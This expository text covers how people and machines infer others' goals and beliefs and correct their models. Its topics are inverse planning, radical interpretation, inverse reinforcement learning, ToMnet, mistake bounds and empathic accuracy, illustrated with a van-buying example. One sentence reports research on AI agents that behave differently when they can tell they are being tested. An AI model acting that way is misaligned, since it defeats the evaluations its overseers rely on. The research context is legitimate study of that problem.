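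The alien could see the whole maze, so there was no need to infer its beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the inference to beliefs. In its main example, a student leaves the office to buy lunch. A Korean food truck is parked nearby, and a building hides a second parking space. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, then turns back and buys Korean food. Participants concluded that the student had wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, although no Mexican truck appeared.

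The model reaches that conclusion by evaluating combinations of beliefs and desires. For each combination, it calculates what the student would see from each spot, how that would change the student's beliefs, and how probable each step would then be, given that walking takes effort. A student who likes Korean food best, or who already knows what is around the corner, is unlikely to walk past one truck and then come back to it.

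In a second experiment, participants knew the student's preferences and had to infer from the route where three hidden food carts were. Baker and colleagues also tested a formula based only on the direction of movement and two reduced models, one that left out false beliefs and one that left out the effort of walking. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden locations |
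|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement formula inferred beliefs as well as the full model did, but it needed separately fitted weights for each experiment and did much worse on everything else. When the full model was reduced so that it could not attribute false beliefs to the student, it also got worse at inferring what the student wanted, which shows that inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other.

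These correlations measure agreement with human judgement. The aliens and students were drawings with no real goals, so the experiments can't show how often people infer goals correctly. The first experiment in 2017 also left out five paths that no rational agent would have taken, though real buyers sometimes take such paths. Baker and colleagues place their model at what Marr called the computational level, meaning that it describes the function people compute without specifying the steps they use.

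### Interpreting what people say

The buyer's remarks are evidence too, but only if the seller knows what the words mean. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) imagines a linguist studying an entirely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist would naturally translate this as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since the speaker never sees one without the other. Quine argued that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one manual the right one. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

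The philosopher Donald Davidson addressed this problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). The title is his term for understanding a speaker from scratch. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson later gave the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the second mast is in a slightly different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you.

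Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, as the interpreter sees it, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view seems to call something by the wrong name, the friend probably uses the word differently. Davidson thought that we have to make this assumption, because if we took most of a person's beliefs to be false, we would have no basis for working out what the person meant.

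This form of charity invites egocentric error because it credits the speaker with the interpreter's own opinions. In a 1974 paper also titled "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis proposed a better version, in which we attribute to other people the beliefs and desires they ought to have given their life history, including the mistakes we would have made in their place. The seller shouldn't assume that the buyer knows the gearbox is sound, because the seller wouldn't know it either after one short test drive. Richard Grandy had made a similar suggestion in 1973 and called it the principle of humanity. Both proposals come close to self-emulation, because interpreters have to work out what they would think in someone else's situation.

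Dennett's intentional stance applies the principle of charity to prediction by assuming that the agent is rational. Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as the same assumption used in reverse, to infer mental states from actions. Dennett also held that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. On this view, a chess computer has beliefs to some extent, whatever hardware it runs on. If two sets of beliefs and desires predict an agent equally well, there may be no deeper fact about which set it has.

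The buyer of a van speaks the seller's language, so the seller mainly has to worry about honesty. Suppose that, after the two fast purchases, the buyer says "I'm in no hurry, I just want a good price." A buyer who wants a low price would say this, but so might one who wants speed, because admitting to being in a hurry would weaken their bargaining position. Let *h* be the probability that this buyer tells the truth even when it weakens their position, and suppose that otherwise the buyer always claims to care about price. A price-seeker then makes the remark with probability 1 and a speed-seeker with probability 1 − *h*.

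The seller applies Bayes' rule to the remark as to any other action. If *h* is 0.9, the seller's confidence that the buyer wants speed falls from 88 per cent to about 42. If *h* is 0.5, it falls only to 79 per cent, and if *h* is 0 it doesn't change, because every buyer would have said the same thing. With *h* at 0.5, the probability that the buyer is the honest type also drops to about 11 per cent, because the remark fits so badly with the purchases.

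A remark that hurts the speaker's own position is much stronger evidence than one that helps it. The buyer in the original example let slip that a delivery contract starts on Monday. A buyer who wants a lower price would have little reason to invent that, except perhaps to rush the seller into a deal. If the other party is a language model, experiments have to establish how reliable its statements about itself are.

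### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

So far, the seller has assumed that the buyer tends to choose what they want. Suppose instead that the buyer wants a low price but tends to choose against that preference, with a β of −1. The noisy-choice formula gives this buyer a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) of picking the fast, expensive roof rack, which is 0.73 again. The purchases therefore fit this buyer just as well as one who wants speed and tends to choose it. Observing more choices between fast and cheap will not help the seller tell which kind of buyer this is.

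A different kind of choice would distinguish the speed-seeker from the perverse price-seeker. If they can buy a cheaper van today or a more expensive one next week, the speed-seeker will probably take the cheaper van and the perverse price-seeker the more expensive one. But no choice could distinguish the perverse price-seeker from a buyer who competently seeks high prices, because changing the sign of β has the same effect as changing the sign of every utility.

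In artificial intelligence, inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns a high total score under a given reward function, which scores what happens. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the policy. One reason to do this, given by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than the policy does.

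In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

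Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the bad ones, even though such a planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a program correctly describes what the buyer wants and how the buyer pursues it, putting one minus sign in front of the wants and another in the planner gives a program that produces the same behaviour with the opposite goals. The two extra signs add almost nothing to the program's length.

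Some useless explanations may even be simpler than the true one. Any full explanation of the buyer has to contain enough information to reproduce the buyer's behaviour. Explanations on which the buyer wants nothing and just behaves that way, or wants to do exactly what they do, contain little else. The true explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a complete account of human bias would have to include that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the true explanation longer, but they offer this part as a conjecture, and all their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

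The ambiguity matters even to a seller who only wants to predict what the buyer will do, because the seller has seen only a few purchases and has to extend them to a sale of a different kind. A speed-seeker and a perverse price-seeker can make the same choices in all of those purchases and still choose differently about the van. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, in which case all the rival explanations make the same predictions. Even then, the ambiguity is dangerous for someone who wants to help the buyer, since serving the wrong goal could be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

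### Adding assumptions and other evidence

In practice nobody worries that the buyer is a perverse price-seeker, because people aren't like that. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and note that people often judge one another's preferences and mistakes similarly. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. Lewis had taken a similar view of interpretation. He held that if two very different interpretations of a person ever satisfied all the constraints we had found, we must have missed some.

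Self-emulation is one way to supply such assumptions. A seller who imagines being the buyer assumes, without having to state it, that the buyer has roughly human wants and pursues them in a roughly human way. These assumptions are probably about right for another person. If the buyer isn't a product of evolution, the seller needs some other reason to believe them, such as knowing that a company built its purchasing program to save money.

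Another response is to describe people's mistakes more accurately. The noisy-choice formula treats mistakes as independent. After ten fast, expensive purchases, it would put the odds that the buyer wants speed at e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. But the buyer may intend to wait for a bargain each time and lose patience at the last minute. The same weakness would then explain all ten purchases, and they would not justify the seller's near-certainty.

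Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to account for an agent's biases when inferring its reward. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues modelled people who overvalue immediate rewards, and others have modelled attitudes to risk. Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many such biases in 2021 and found that a wrong model of the agent can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the biases from data, but had serious practical difficulties.

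Watching an agent in more varied situations also resolves some of the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ in the right way, the inferred rewards will carry over to new environments even when the observer can't identify the rewards completely. This works when the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses, but more varied observations can't distinguish the perverse price-seeker from the buyer who likes high prices.

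People also reveal what they want by how they react. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, varied whether an agent wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and asked participants to infer its mental states from its emotional reactions. In every condition, participants could infer what the agent wanted. If the buyer's face falls at the words "ready next week", the seller learns something that the purchases didn't show. But this inference also assumes that people look disappointed when they don't get what they want. The seller knows this about humans but may not know anything similar about a machine.

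### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred goals. Some do. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging how random an agent is only rescales its inferred reward. If the buyer's true β is 2 and the seller assumes 1, the seller will think that the buyer cares twice as much about speed as they really do. The seller will still be right that the buyer prefers speed, and will still predict the same choices. (Getting the sign of β wrong would reverse the preference, of course.)

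Other errors are more serious. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate began to work out which errors a model can tolerate. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. It treats two reward functions as identical if they rank every possible policy in the same order. It compares rankings because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that a very mild error in the model of the agent can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their result doesn't establish how often this happens. Chan's experiments are somewhat more encouraging, because better models gave smaller errors.

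Skalse and Abate also distinguish between inferring rewards to find out what someone wants and inferring them to reproduce someone's behaviour. In the second case, a wrong reward function is acceptable if it leads to the right behaviour. A seller who only wants to predict the buyer is in much the same position, as long as the van sale resembles the purchases the seller has seen.

Often the seller's mistake is about the buyer's circumstances. Perhaps the cheap roof rack had sold out, so the buyer never had a choice. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that being wrong about an agent's options can be catastrophic. Or perhaps the buyer had read bad reviews of the cheap rack. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this second kind of mistake with medical decisions in mind, where a doctor's choice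 can look poor because the records omit something the doctor saw. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the choices look optimal. Before concluding that the buyer is careless with money, a seller using this approach would ask what the buyer might have known.

Or the buyer may have been new to buying roof racks and may since have learned that they can wait a week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, even those that allow for human error, assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same. Agents may also behave differently because someone is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of observations may not identify the goals of an agent that can tell when it is being tested, even if they would identify the goals of an agent that can't.

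### Learning how to infer

Inverse planning requires a person to specify how goals and beliefs lead to actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn this from examples. ToMnet is shown many agents moving around small grid worlds and learns to predict what each will do. It has three parts. The character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing its general tendencies. The mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net uses both lists and the current scene to predict such things as the probability of each possible next move.

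ToMnet's weights store what it has learned about agents in general, much like the prior in Bayes' rule, and the character net's output corresponds to the updated estimate for one agent. For very simple agents that moved at random with fixed preferences for certain directions, ToMnet's predictions were close to those of the exact Bayesian calculation. ToMnet also learned to distinguish strong preferences from convenience. If an agent had walked a long way to reach an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out orange again, but if the agent had just taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was nearest next time.

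Rabinowitz and colleagues then used neural networks as the agents. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones. It learned to distinguish the three kinds without any labels. It also divided the agents without memory into those that followed walls on their left and those that followed walls on their right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

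ToMnet also passed a version of the Maxi test. Objects in the grid world sometimes swapped places when the agent was too far away to see the swap. ToMnet's input included the swap, but it still predicted that the agent would go back to where its favourite object had been, even when it had been trained without swaps. However, it modelled what the agent could see only approximately, and overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agent's behaviour.

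ToMnet is a surrogate model, since it doesn't use its own decision-making to predict what agents will do. Rabinowitz and colleagues also didn't redesign it to resemble each kind of agent. It predicts future behaviour directly from past behaviour, without having to choose a reward function, so it avoids much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. To get ToMnet to report agents' beliefs, though, the researchers had to train the agents to state their beliefs and then train ToMnet on those statements. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method will scale in its current form, because people don't usually have such direct access to what others believe.

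ToMnet's predictions about a new agent depend on which agents it was trained on. When it was trained only on agents that nearly always repeated the same move, it made worse predictions about erratic agents. Training it on both kinds fixed this. Every agent acted in a simple grid world that was fully observable to ToMnet. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) adds that ToMnet needs a lot of training data.

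Several later systems keep ToMnet's three-part design. According to the review, ToMnet+ also infers social relationships from how agents interact, and predicts where an agent wants to go with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Trait-ToM uses what it learns about an agent's character to adjust the weights of the prediction network. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, with a single network that can predict several types of teammate from the point of view of several types of observer.

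Other researchers have returned to explicit inference, using language models to help. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) describes a system that combines language models with Bayesian inverse planning to answer questions about what people in a household are thinking, based on video and text. Cuzzolin also reports that most authors doubt that language models have a theory of mind, though some of the studies behind that doubt tested models as old as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine meeting an unfamiliar agent should first simulate the agent using the machine's own way of thinking, then keep revising the model as it gains experience.

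## Correcting the model when its predictions fail

The seller predicts that the buyer will accept 9,200 dollars, but the buyer says no and goes home. The seller's model may be wrong about what the buyer believes. Perhaps the buyer heard a noise in third gear and thinks the gearbox is about to fail. The model may be wrong about what the buyer wants. Perhaps the buyer has already hired a van for Monday and only wants this one to resell at a profit. Or the model may be wrong about how the buyer decides. The seller imagined being the buyer and accepted immediately, but this buyer always waits overnight before making a large purchase.

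The refusal fits all of these explanations. It also fits a correct model, because if the forecast of 70 per cent acceptance is right, the agent will still refuse three times in ten.

The buyer's next move will be more informative. A mechanic's report should bring back a buyer who worries about the gearbox, but not the reseller, who will only come back for a lower price. The cautious buyer will phone tomorrow without prompting. Correcting a model is therefore a loop in which the predictor makes a prediction, observes what happens, lists the changes to the model that would have given the right answer, looks for an observation that would distinguish between those changes, and revises the model.

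Inverse planning automatically revises the beliefs and goals but does not change the rest of the model. In the roof rack example, the noisy-choice formula stayed the same.

### Crossing out wrong hypotheses

In the simplest case, there is a known limit on how many mistakes the loop will make. Suppose the seller has a list of hypotheses about the buyer, each specifying exactly what the buyer will do in any situation, and one of them is right. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) describes the halving algorithm, which Littlestone used in 1988 to prove limits on mistakes. The predictor follows the majority of the hypotheses that have been right so far, then crosses out every hypothesis that turns out wrong. Whenever the prediction fails, the majority was wrong, so at least half of the remaining hypotheses are crossed out.

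The seller can halve a list of N hypotheses at most log₂ N times before only the true one remains. For a million hypotheses, log₂ N is 19.9, so the seller makes at most 19 mistakes. A less careful seller might use any hypothesis that fits so far until it fails. Each mistake may then eliminate only one hypothesis, and *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives a worst case of N − 1 mistakes, or 999,999.

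*Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) applies halving to hypotheses that consist of a single cut-off point, such as a buyer's price limit. Suppose the buyer accepts any price up to a secret limit, which is one of 1,024 whole-dollar amounts. The seller predicts as if the limit were the middle amount still possible, and makes at most ten mistakes, even if an adversary chooses which prices come up.

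The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. A seller who has predicted a hundred small purchases correctly may still be wrong about the van. The method also fails if the buyer is occasionally careless, since a single slip eliminates the true hypothesis. A straightforward version has to go through the whole list of hypotheses for every prediction, which no computer could do for a list of 2³⁰⁰, even though the guarantee would allow only 300 mistakes.

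### Weighing hypotheses instead

A seller who expects slips can lower a hypothesis's weight when it predicts badly, without ruling it out. The seller did this in the roof rack example by averaging over the two goals. Statisticians call such a weighted average a Bayesian mixture.

Log loss measures how good such predictions are. It is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is 0.69 if the predictor gave the actual outcome 50 per cent, 0.11 if it gave 90 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent. Even someone who knew the true hypothesis would have some loss, because the buyer's choices are partly random. The predictor's excess loss is its own loss minus that amount.

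Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out a limit on the total. If *w* is the weight that the predictor gave the true hypothesis at the start, the total expected excess log loss is at most ln(1/*w*), however long the predictions go on. The proof is short. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of choices is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, and the true hypothesis is one of the terms, so

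mixture's probability of the sequence ≥ *w* × true probability of the sequence

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the limit. If the seller gave the truth a 1 per cent chance, the total excess loss is at most ln 100, or 4.6, which is less than the loss from giving fifty-fifty odds on seven certain outcomes. If the seller gave it a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is 13.8. This is the same as the halving algorithm's limit of 19.9, but in natural logarithms instead of base 2.

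The mixture has to give the true hypothesis a weight above zero. If the buyer is also trying to work out the seller, the true hypothesis has to describe how the buyer learns. When hypotheses contain an adjustable number, such as β, Hutter shows that the total excess keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so the average excess per prediction still shrinks towards zero.

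Hutter favours a scheme that gives every conceivable hypothesis some weight, and simpler ones more. The scheme is uncomputable, so real predictors can only approximate it. Which hypotheses count as simple also depends partly on the predictor's own machine. As with halving, the limit applies to the total error. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that when the truth is partly random, an unlikely run of observations can make the scheme's predictions less accurate than expected.

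### Questioning a machine

Both methods require the seller to have the hypotheses ready. If the counterparty is a simple enough machine, the seller can instead build the right hypothesis by asking questions. The purchasing program might be a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves from one state to another with each input. It would take in a series of offers and end in a state where it accepts or one where it doesn't.

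*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns such a machine from two types of query. A membership query checks one case, for instance whether the program accepts after offers of 9,800, 9,500 and 9,200. An equivalence query checks whether a complete model is right. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a series of offers that the model gets wrong. L* makes membership queries until it has enough consistent answers to construct a model, then submits the model in an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it uses that, often with further membership queries, to build a better model.

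L* always ends with the smallest automaton that behaves exactly as the program does. The number of steps it takes is polynomial in the number of states in that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

A seller who has only records of the program's past deals is much worse off. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) cites a 1978 proof by Gold that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of records is NP-hard, so every known method takes impractically long on some cases. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how software agents predict one another, reports that settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

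*Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts Edward Moore's proof that membership queries alone can't identify an unknown automaton in finite time. They are enough if the predictor knows how many states the automaton has, but the number of queries can grow exponentially. For example, the program might work like a combination lock, behaving ordinarily unless it receives one particular series of twenty high and low offers, and there are about a million such series to try.

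Usually nobody is available to answer equivalence queries, so people approximate them by testing. If a model passes 300 random tests, the seller can be about 95 per cent confident that it is wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases drawn in the same way. The tests could still miss the combination lock. L* also starts every question from the beginning, so the seller can use it on a program that they can restart, but not on a human buyer, who remembers the last offer.

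### When the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose the buyer runs two depots and buys for each in turn. One always needs its orders immediately and the other can wait, so the purchases go fast, cheap, fast, cheap. The seller doesn't know about the depots and still considers only two hypotheses, that the buyer wants speed or that it wants a low price, with a β of 1.

The first fast purchase raises the probability that the buyer wants speed from 0.5 to 0.73. The cheap purchase that follows brings it back to 0.5, and this cycle repeats, so after a thousand purchases the seller's estimate is still 0.5. The seller would predict better by tossing a coin, because they think the two options equally likely before each fast purchase and give the fast option a 61 per cent chance before each cheap one.

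The seller's model is misspecified because neither hypothesis describes the buyer. The seller updates correctly every time, but no amount of evidence can lead to a hypothesis that the model doesn't include. The seller could add a third hypothesis, "alternates, starting with the fast option", giving it a prior weight of only 1 per cent and splitting the remaining 99 per cent equally between the other two. The seller assumes that an alternating buyer sticks to the pattern 95 per cent of the time.

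| Purchases seen | Probability that the buyer alternates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 10 | 95% |

Each fast-and-cheap pair has a probability of 0.95², or 0.90, if the buyer alternates, and 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.20, under either of the other hypotheses. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds of alternation by about 4.6. After ten purchases, the seller has incurred almost all of the 4.6 units of excess loss that the mixture limit allows. A seller who initially gave alternation a probability of one in a million would reach about even odds after 18 purchases. If the initial probability were zero, it would stay at zero after any number of purchases.

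A predictor that considers the right hypothesis unlikely makes a few extra mistakes, but one that lacks the hypothesis entirely can make any number of them. This is because correction only selects among the models that the predictor can express. A seller who relies on self-emulation can therefore select only among the buyers whom the seller can imagine being.

sbenthall (2014), in *prediction and capacity to represent*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a predictor must be able to represent the agent's internal structure. A commenter objected that one can know that birds migrate at certain times of year while knowing nothing about their insides. The objection is sound, since "alternates" predicts the buyer very well without any mention of depots. But another commenter, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that a statistical model is enough only for someone who never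 interacts with the agent. If the seller offers a discount for waiting a week, the buyer's answer will depend on which depot the purchase is for, and the alternation rule has nothing in it about discounts.

Missing hypotheses aren't always so harmful. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Samuel Barrett and colleagues in which software agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners to catch prey on a grid. The agents could do well even when a partner's true type was not on their list of hypotheses, as long as a similar enough type was.

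### Noticing that every hypothesis is wrong

If a predictor uses the halving algorithm and its list doesn't contain the truth, it will eventually cross out every hypothesis, and the empty list makes the failure obvious. A Bayesian mixture gives no such warning. Albrecht and Stone explain that its probabilities compare the hypotheses only with one another, so a hypothesis can end up with all of the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

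One remedy is to test each hypothesis on its own against what the buyer did. Suppose the buyer chose the fast option in ten of twenty purchases. The seller should doubt both hypotheses, because a buyer who wanted speed would have only about a 2 per cent chance of choosing it ten times or fewer, and a buyer who wanted a low price would be just as unlikely to choose it ten times or more.

However, the same count fits a buyer who tosses a coin. To notice the alternation, the seller has to count how often the buyer repeats the previous choice. A coin-tosser would get through twenty purchases without a repeat about once in 500,000 tries. A test can expose only the kind of error it measures, so the seller needs some idea beforehand of what might be wrong.

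A failed test doesn't show why a model is wrong or how to fix it, and Albrecht and Stone list this among the field's open problems. An agent that keeps rejecting its model can switch to a different learning method or fall back on a cautious strategy that doesn't rely on the model. Some systems add new models instead. One by Michael Rovatsos and colleagues compares each new partner with the types it already knows and, if none is close, learns a new automaton and keeps it for later.

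### Patching

A seller can always make a failed model fit by adding exceptions. For example, to a model in which the buyer wants speed, the seller could add exceptions for roof racks, for March and for one occasion involving tyres. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* describes the extreme version of this for automata, called a trie. A trie is a tree with a path for every sequence in the records and the right answer at the end of each path. It is easy to build and fits the past data perfectly, but it doesn't generalise to new cases.

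The fit is worthless as evidence because a seller who adds exceptions freely could have fitted any of the roughly one million possible lists of twenty fast or cheap purchases. The alternation rule could have failed at any of the purchases. Suppose the seller had divided nearly all of the prior probability equally among the million lists and given alternation its usual 1 per cent. After twenty alternating purchases, alternation would be nearly 4,000 times as probable as the list that fits them. A mixture therefore penalises patching automatically, but only if the predictor wrote the patches down as hypotheses in advance. People normally think of patches afterwards, when it's easy to forget how many other patches would have served as well.

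When a prediction made by self-emulation fails, people usually patch the model by assuming the other person was in some mood. A seller might think, "I would have said yes, so the buyer must have been in a bad mood." That could explain any refusal, but it may still be true, and the seller can test it by working out what else it implies. A bad mood should also have shown in how the buyer said goodbye, and it should be gone by the next day. If the seller can't think of anything else the patch predicts, it probably won't help with the next prediction either.

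L* avoids the problem by making more queries after a counterexample, rather than just recording the exception. It always looks for the smallest machine that fits all the answers.

### Choosing a good test

The best test of two models is a situation in which they confidently predict different things. Suppose the seller wants to know whether the buyer prefers speed or alternates between fast and cheap. If the last purchase was cheap, both hypotheses predict that the next will be fast, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, so a fast purchase multiplies the odds in favour of alternation by only 1.3. If the last purchase was fast, a speed-seeker will buy cheap with probability 0.27 and an alternator with probability 0.95, so a cheap purchase multiplies the odds by 3.5. If both models make the same predictions about a test, repeating it cannot help the seller choose between them, which is why more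 choices between fast and cheap could not distinguish a speed-seeker from a perverse price-seeker.

When there are many hypotheses, a good question divides them evenly. If the buyer's limit is one of 1,024 amounts and the seller can ask "would you pay this much?" and get honest answers, the seller can find the limit in ten questions by halving the remaining amounts each time. Starting at the top and coming down a dollar at a time could take a thousand.

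But few buyers will answer ten questions about their limit, and the questions may change the answer. Pretending that another buyer is on the way would be a good test of how urgently this one needs a van, but it might also send them to another seller. Albrecht and Stone warn that agents which explore by acting at random ignore this risk. Better methods estimate the value of the information an action would reveal, along with its effect on the rest of the interaction. They have to consider every way the interaction might continue, so the computation grows exponentially, and some methods reduce it by looking only one step ahead. Albrecht and Stone considered safe exploration neglected in 2018, two decades after researchers first pointed out the problem.

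### Asking instead of imagining

Across the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), telling some participants to imagine the other person's point of view made them slightly less accurate, with an effect of −0.23 standard deviations. Participants judged emotions from faces, told real smiles from fake ones, spotted lies, and predicted what strangers or their own partners would like. In a preliminary survey, 68 per cent of respondents expected the instruction to help.

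The last experiment compared imagining a partner's views with asking about them. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point agreement scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Because the partners answered in conversation, these predictors then had to convert the answers into ratings.

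| Strategy | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagining | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half | 6.4–7.4 | 1.15–1.21 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asking about all | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

Asking clearly improved accuracy. Imagining led to a significantly larger average error than no instruction, but not to significantly fewer exactly correct answers. Everyone greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and those who had asked were hardly more confident than those who hadn't. Someone correcting their model of another agent may therefore not notice which of their methods is working.

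Self-emulation may still be useful despite these results. Eyal and colleagues point out that participants without the instruction were also trying to work out what the other person thought, and some of them presumably did it by imagining. Extra imagining didn't improve accuracy, and it gives the predictor no new information. It tended to reduce egocentric error, but that only helps when the two people differ. In an earlier study by Hoch (1987), spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them.

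Asking also improved people's predictions only for the half of the statements they had discussed. The researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated, so learning one opinion didn't help people predict another. In real life, opinions tend to go together, so correcting one prediction should improve others. The partners also had no reason to lie, unlike the buyer of a van.

Eyal and colleagues cite another experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2017) that is more encouraging for self-emulation. Participants guessed how somebody had felt about a series of emotive pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, and others looked at the same pictures. Those who saw the pictures were far more accurate, although people tended to expect the face to be more useful. Their own reactions were a good model of the other person's once they had the same input.

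### How accurately people read each other

The psychologist William Ickes developed the standard way to measure how well people can tell what someone else is thinking. Two people have a conversation on camera. One of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other watches the recording, stopped at the same places, and writes down a guess. Independent judges give each guess 2 points if it has essentially the same content as the real thought or feeling, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The guesser's empathic accuracy is their total points as a percentage of the maximum.

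In an interview with Meet Innovators (2011), Ickes put the baseline at about 5 per cent. Strangers score about 20 per cent after a first conversation and close friends about 30. Married couples do about as well as friends or slightly better, and hardly anyone gets above 60. Similar guesses earn half marks, so someone could score 30 per cent by being roughly right about six thoughts in ten without getting any exactly right.

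These figures suggest that people get the details of one another's thoughts wrong most of the time, even though they have similar minds and have just been in the same conversation. Their task is harder than the seller's, since the seller only needs to know whether the buyer will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* gives a similar accuracy range of 25 to 35 per cent. It adds that people are poor judges of their own accuracy and that accuracy tends to decline in long marriages. The decline may occur because couples who think they know each other stop checking whether their guesses are right.

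A high score doesn't show that someone used self-emulation. In the 1950s Lee Cronbach criticised an earlier test of empathy, in which people guessed how others would rate their own personalities, because anyone with an accurate stereotype could do well on it. Ickes's method measures only how accurate the guesses are, so it can't distinguish self-emulation from stereotyping either. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East. Students whose guesses were more stereotypical were more accurate. Hodges and Kezer had expected stereotypes to make the guesses worse, and suggest that the stereotypes may have been less negative than they had assumed.

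What the other person says is a better guide than how they look. In one earlier study that Hodges and Kezer review, people who only heard a conversation did about as well as people who also saw it, and both groups did much better than people who saw the video with the words muffled. In another, a transcript alone was more useful than video without sound.

Accuracy also improves with practice on the same person. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, list familiarity as one of the best-supported predictors of accuracy, along with using the person's words and having accurate general knowledge about people like them. People guessing a therapy client's thoughts improved faster with feedback on what the client had really been thinking than from exposure alone.

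## Counterparties that model you in return or are more capable than you

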